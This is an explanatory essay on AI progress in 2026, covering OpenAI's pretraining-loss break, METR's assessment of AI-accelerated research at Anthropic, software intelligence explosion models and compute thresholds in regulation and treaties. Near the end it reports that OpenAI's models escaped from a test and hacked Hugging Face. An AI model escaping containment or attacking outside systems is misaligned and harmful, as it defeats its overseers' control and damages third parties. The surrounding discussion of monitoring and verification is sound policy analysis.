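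Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham published METR's analysis of the series. They also fitted two lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about 11 months at the later one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend.

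The speed-up looks large partly because the earlier rate was low. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, and it has recently fallen about three times as fast. The flat stretch also partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to build. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. In between, OpenAI went back to smaller models and concentrated on post-training.

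OpenAI has not published the unavoidable loss or the slope of its scaling curve, so it is hard to say how much of the recent fall in loss came from compute and how much from better methods. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, going from 0.90 to 0.76 with an unchanged method takes about 11 times as much compute. If it is 0.7, the same fall takes about 800 times as much. A laboratory could plausibly increase its compute 11-fold in less than two years, but an 800-fold gain would almost certainly need better methods too.

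### A delay, a backlog or faster research?

OpenAI may have used more compute, a better method or both. If the method improved, researchers may have been discovering things faster, perhaps with AI's help, or OpenAI may have finally used several years of discoveries in one model.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, argues for a delay followed by a backlog. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. That left time for a further increase in scale, or several overlapping ones, using compute that had built up during the delay.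 gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

To see how large such a backlog could be, suppose that each year researchers cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third, and the available compute grows fivefold. If a laboratory cannot use either improvement for two years, its next successful model will be trained nine times as efficiently and with 25 times as much compute. Effective compute rises 225-fold at once, although neither research nor chip supply has sped up. In the calculation above, that would be more than enough if 0.5 of the loss is unavoidable, but not if 0.7 is.

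The timing also suggests that a backlog explains the start of the break better than AI-assisted research does. Researchers must have developed most of the methods for a March 2026 model in the previous two years, when AI helped them less. This argument is weaker for models from later in 2026.

If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall should continue or get faster as the models improve. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki considers it conceivable that many fundamental advances in pretraining will come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Work that OpenAI had saved up before 2026 would not easily explain another year of equally rapid progress.

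### Why benchmark scores show no second bend

If pretraining suddenly began improving much faster, we would expect finished models to do the same. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, but June was only four months after the break in OpenAI's loss. If the rate of progress had doubled in February, the top score would have been only about 5 points above the line by June, close to the edge of the 90% prediction interval, and about 8 points above it by September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, almost exactly on the line. One score isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against a doubling.

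On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed as an explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in how well they predict text. Techkoll reports that they also found no break in METR's own capability index. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both kinds of progress, while pretraining loss reflects only improvements in text prediction.

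Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points a year on the index. Before the break, 12 points come from better use of reasoning and 2 from better pretraining. Afterwards, 4 come from reasoning and 10 from pretraining. Pretraining's contribution rises fivefold, but the index keeps rising at the same rate.

This explanation works only if progress in reasoning slowed around the time progress in pretraining sped up, and by about as much. That would be quite a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and compute from reasoning to pretraining. METR presents the explanation as a possibility, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. The discrepancy could also come from the measurements. OpenAI used a small sample of code, and nobody knows whether a one-point gain on the ECI means the same improvement in ability at every level.

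### How much faster is Anthropic improving?

METR had better access for its eleven-week study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

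METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

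*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The published figures alone would not support the 80%, which is the judgement of people who saw the data.

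### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Let c be the growth rate of training compute and m that of efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale, so that effective compute grows at the rate c + m. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the new growth rate of efficiency has to be

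m′ = 2(c + m) − c = 2m + c.

Dividing by m gives

m′/m = 2 + c/m.

Methods now have to improve three times as fast as before if they and compute had been contributing equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods had been contributing twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, so that

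research output = √(labour × experimental compute).

With experimental compute held constant, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up in researchers' work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

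The result depends on the disputed split between compute and method. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of three a year, methods have to improve 3.5 times as fast and labour has to rise 12-fold, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If methods reduce it by a factor of ten a year, labour has to rise 7-fold. The result depends even more on the size of the acceleration. With METR's figure of 1.4 and equal contributions from compute and method, methods have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and labour has to rise about threefold.

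The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't show that it did. The only independent check is whether the result agrees with the staff's own reports, which it does, but those reports may be unreliable. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from the company's Mythos model, but Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the true figure was about 1.6.

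The cause helps determine whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said it might do so imminently.

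### One speed-up per laboratory

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist suggests instead that the 2024 acceleration looked industry-wide because OpenAI sped up and then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. If the whole field had accelerated both times, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, from scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning, but a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for the 2024 speed-up, since AI agents were not yet good enough.

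Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

| Anthropic's models | Score at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 119.5 to 126.5 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 126.5 to 146.9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

The scores support nostalgebraist's dates, with little change in 2024 and a clear speed-up after September 2025. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on whether Claude Fable 5 is included. If the last period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate is only 16 points a year.

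A few strong models can look like a lasting acceleration. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought this was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A laboratory can't repeat such an increase every few months, so progress would slow again.

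METR's later data suggest that a single jump isn't the whole explanation. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos fits the data well if progress after it is 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's own use of Mythos caused a moderate acceleration on top of the jump. A reader who credits the jump to a larger model and the faster progress after it to AI assistance would attribute less of the speed-up to AI assistance than one who fits a single steeper line.

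Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation either. Kaplan writes that scaling it up greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed pretraining loss. Yet Anthropic's loss fell between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic must also have improved its pretraining. METR thinks the loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. nostalgebraist's account could still explain most of the rise in benchmark scores, and it matches METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025. nostalgebraist and METR disagree mainly about why progress has stayed fast since.

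Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates an increase in research effort from an increase in the progress each unit of effort yields. AI assistance increases the effort. A discovery such as large-scale reinforcement learning raises the yield, because it gives researchers something new and easy to improve. Davidson thinks both contributed. Someone who doubts that AI assistance mattered much has to conclude that research became more productive for another reason.

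### What Kaplan's compute figure rules out

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

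Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, from July 2025, and gives it a score of 147. The seven Claude models from the first seven months of 2026 in Epoch AI's data all scored at least 152. Unless all seven were exceptions to Kaplan's statement, Anthropic got a higher score with less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right, larger training runs can't explain that difference. Better methods, in the broad sense that includes data, are the most likely explanation, although the comparison doesn't control for inference compute.

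Kaplan's statement also weakens the idea that Anthropic's frontier models have depended on ever larger training runs. Together with METR's conclusion about training compute, it makes compute an unlikely main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But an upper limit does not show how fast compute grew. If one model used 10^25 operations and its successor used 9 × 10^25, compute would have grown ninefold with both models under the limit. The word "most" also allows for a few much larger runs, and Mythos could have been one of them.

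The statement also doesn't explain why progress became faster. Even if methods contribute 70% of progress every year, faster growth in training compute could cause the acceleration in a particular year. Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute, since researchers need compute for experiments, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures cover only Anthropic, so they can't show whether larger runs caused the break in OpenAI's loss.

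### Which disclosures would decide the matter?

The explanations predict different things about the companies' internal records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | The old method comes close to the new loss when given the new compute |
| A backlog of research | Most of the techniques in the 2026 models date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Faster discovery of better methods | Efficiency at a fixed, modest scale has improved faster since late 2025 |
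| AI speeding up research | Discovery sped up more than staff numbers and experimental compute can explain |
| Scaled-up reinforcement learning | Scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose faster as reinforcement-learning compute grew |

To explain the break in OpenAI's loss, the most useful disclosure would be the training compute of each of the 13 models and the scaling curve of a method from before 2026. Anyone could then work out the loss that the old method would have reached with the new compute. OpenAI could instead publish each model's compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older method, which would show how much the methods had improved without revealing what they were. A scaling curve for the same test data would also show how much of the loss is unavoidable. The gain in the earlier calculation ranges from 11-fold to 800-fold depending on that amount.

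OpenAI or an outside evaluator could test the explanation in METR's December note by running the same models with several fixed limits on output tokens. If the note is right, scores with very short answers should have risen faster since February 2026, and the benefit of long reasoning should have grown more slowly than before.

The role of AI assistance is harder to establish because Anthropic's models, staff and experimental compute all grew together. METR saw far more of the company's records than the public did and was still very uncertain. For more convincing evidence, a laboratory could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams restricted to one from a year earlier, give them equal compute for experiments, and compare the efficiency gains they found. Projects lasting a few months would miss slower effects, but the comparison would measure what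 AI adds without relying on researchers' impressions.

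## What do forecasters do with the split?

Compute and methods have improved together for more than a decade, so a forecaster who extends the trend doesn't need to know how much each contributed. The split matters when one of them might depart from its trend, for example because laboratories run short of chips, AI takes over the research into better methods, or governments limit the size of training runs.

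### From effective compute to a date

Forecasters often multiply projected training compute by the projected efficiency of methods to get effective compute, then find the year it reaches a required level. Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model used this approach and based the required level partly on comparisons with the human brain. Forecasters using this approach have assumed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence with about 10^36 FLOP.

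The date at which effective compute reaches a given level depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP and training compute grows fourfold a year. Effective compute would reach 10^36 FLOP, a ten-billion-fold increase, in about 14 years if methods become 1.3 times as efficient each year, 9 years if they become three times as efficient, and 6 years if they become ten times as efficient.

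Cotra's median date was around 2050. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's point that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Cotra had deliberately lowered the estimate of software progress, partly because benchmark results can exaggerate progress on real work. The worry is reasonable, since brief practice on test-like questions can raise a model's score a lot, but the correction seems to have been too large.

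### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

Models like Cotra's let methods improve at a set rate each year, whatever happens to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead assume that researchers find better methods by running experiments, so progress depends on the compute available for them. If A is the efficiency of methods and E is experimental compute, their assumption amounts to

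growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β.

Here k is a constant, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of efficiency.

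Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Compute growth then slows to twofold a year, which is half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale.

| | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3 | 12 | 2.8 years |
| Slowdown, methods improve with time | 3 | 6 | 3.9 years |
| Slowdown, methods depend on compute | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.6 years |

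The two forecasts differ even more if compute stops growing altogether. Efficiency still triples every year in the first, while in the second it grows by a smaller percentage each year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents would then reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, rather than in 2029 without the slowdown. Reaching 80% on these tasks would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The delays are also longer if additional compute has diminishing effects on time horizons, as the Llama and Qwen results weakly suggest. In that case, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

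Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The Llama and Qwen comparison tests how time horizons respond to compute when the method is fixed. The long delays depend on the assumption that compute drives the discovery of methods, which the comparison doesn't test. Past trends can't easily settle this either, because compute grew over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the date. Ho's observation that capabilities improved during a year of little growth in training compute seems to count against the assumption, but laboratories may have had more compute for experiments that year. Training could be a small share of research compute, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in one of their calculations that it is only a tenth.

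A slowdown in compute growth is plausible within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking all of it would increase their compute only three- to fivefold, and after that they could grow no faster than the supply. The largest data centres showed no sign of a slowdown by June 2026. The record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

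### Could better software alone cause an explosion?

If AI speeds up research into methods, the effect on overall progress depends on how much of that progress comes from better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 to 80%. If research into methods became 25% faster and nothing else changed, overall progress would become 15 to 20% faster.

In a software intelligence explosion, this becomes a feedback loop. AI systems take over the research and improve AI software, which gives them more or better researchers for the next round, while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on

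r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If efficiency triples in a year while research inputs double, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. This means each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

The threshold is 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and its research speed is proportional to the efficiency of its software. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next ones take this long:

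| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

When r is 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve. When r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes so much less time than the last that, by the formula, infinitely many would occur within about 20 months. Some physical limit would stop this before then, but efficiency could rise enormously first.

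Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Ho notes that some assume efficiency improves threefold a year. If it instead improves tenfold, as he guesses, with the same research inputs, r would be about 2.1 times as high, which would make an explosion look much more likely.

### How scale inflates r

These estimates come from years in which training runs grew enormously. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. If research inputs doubled over the period, the larger gain gives an r of 2 and the smaller one gives 0.14. During a software explosion, compute would barely grow, so the smaller gain would be the right one.

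Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. To correct for it, Forethought changes the doubling time for efficiency from 7 months to 13, which would lower an r of 1.5 to 0.8. Nearly all the progress left after this correction comes from the switch to the transformer, so a researcher who doesn't expect another invention of that size would lower r further.

Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before looking into the evidence. Existing models include research effort, sometimes together with experimental compute, as the only source of better software, so they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. AI researchers might not need larger runs if they can find methods that save a lot of compute at today's scale. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them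 already. He still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

Davidson replied in November 2026 that the bias is probably small, because companies are likely to compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. In the example with a new model each year, the measured gain was 3.3 and the gain at constant compute was 2.5, so using the measured gain overstates r by about 30%. If the company compared its methods every four months and they improved evenly over the year, the overstatement would fall to about 10%.

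This is a good answer to the thousandfold example, but even a 10 to 30% error matters when estimates are this close to the threshold. An r of 1.2 becomes 0.92 after a 30% correction. Davidson's figures are also invented, and the companies have not published the measurements needed to replace them.

More frequent measurement also can't show which methods researchers would have found without more compute. Forethought suggests that larger training runs allow new kinds of improvement and make good ideas easier to recognise. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might use up the ideas that work at their scale. Forethought adds that the same effect could make an explosion more likely later. AI researchers with enough chips for runs of 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have discovered at 10^27, so low returns in the past wouldn't rule out high returns at that scale.

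Better data may be a way around the limit. If AI systems can write better training text or build better tasks for reinforcement learning, models could improve without larger training runs. Ho considers this an important possibility, but notes that the value of data may also depend on scale. For example, Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A gain from filtering would still be possible if compute stopped growing, but a laboratory that already had very large runs would get little from it.

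The explosion debate and the forecasts of slower compute growth both depend partly on whether the discovery of methods is limited by compute for experiments or by researchers' work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that compute is the limit. Under that assumption, millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would not cause an explosion.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because developers can calculate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations for models that may pose systemic risks, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework, which the government later withdrew, used 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses 10^26.

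A threshold set in operations stays the same while methods improve. Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 operations is just dangerous enough to need regulation. Later developers can match it with this much compute:

| Yearly saving from better methods | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
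| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover such models again for a little over two years if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, but for only one year if they cut it by a factor of ten. The relevant rate is that of catch-up progress, which may be faster still. At MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold a year, the lower threshold would cover them for ten months.

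Lower thresholds also cover more models that pose little danger. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year had been trained with less than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then asked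 California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

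### Can an agreement still limit training runs?

International agreements face a harder version of the problem because a government may try to train a model in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could account for a country's AI chips and check that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. It lists algorithmic progress among the main difficulties. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 chips for a year. Once better methods reduce the requirement to 10^25 operations, about 800 chips are enough, so inspectors have to find much smaller groups of chips.

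The day after Anthropic's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make new methods public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to do so. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

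Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum, replied that "most" of Anthropic's models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods save a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10^26. Even as guesses, these figures show why the disclosure doesn't prove that small clusters can already produce the most dangerous models. The longer-term problem remains, because if methods kept saving threefold a year, the requirement would fall to about 10^25 in two more years.

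Scale-dependent innovations make a cap on training runs more promising. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would limit runs to 10^24 operations. The treaty would also restrict research into new methods, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, methods would improve more slowly under the cap, and restricting research would be less necessary. A cap would also prevent developers from training large new models to teach small ones, which has been one source of catch-up progress.

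The opposite policy, slowing the improvement of methods while letting compute grow, looks harder to carry out. *AI 2040*, which Forethought also discusses, proposes this and would let training runs reach 10^32 operations by 2035. At that size, even a crude version of a scale-dependent method could have an obvious advantage. Forethought compares this to a badly built transformer that beats an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which researchers would still notice.

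Pachocki suggests that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, rather than on a fixed number of operations, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient pretraining method lowers the loss, so developers can't use it to build a better pretrained model while staying within the limit. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better basis than compute alone. But post-training can raise a model's capabilities at the same loss, and Kaplan says any complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss.

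Larsen and Dean instead propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities, including the experiments that lead to new methods (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay would be shorter if researchers could find better methods with few experiments, and longer if compute limits the discovery of methods as strongly as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume.
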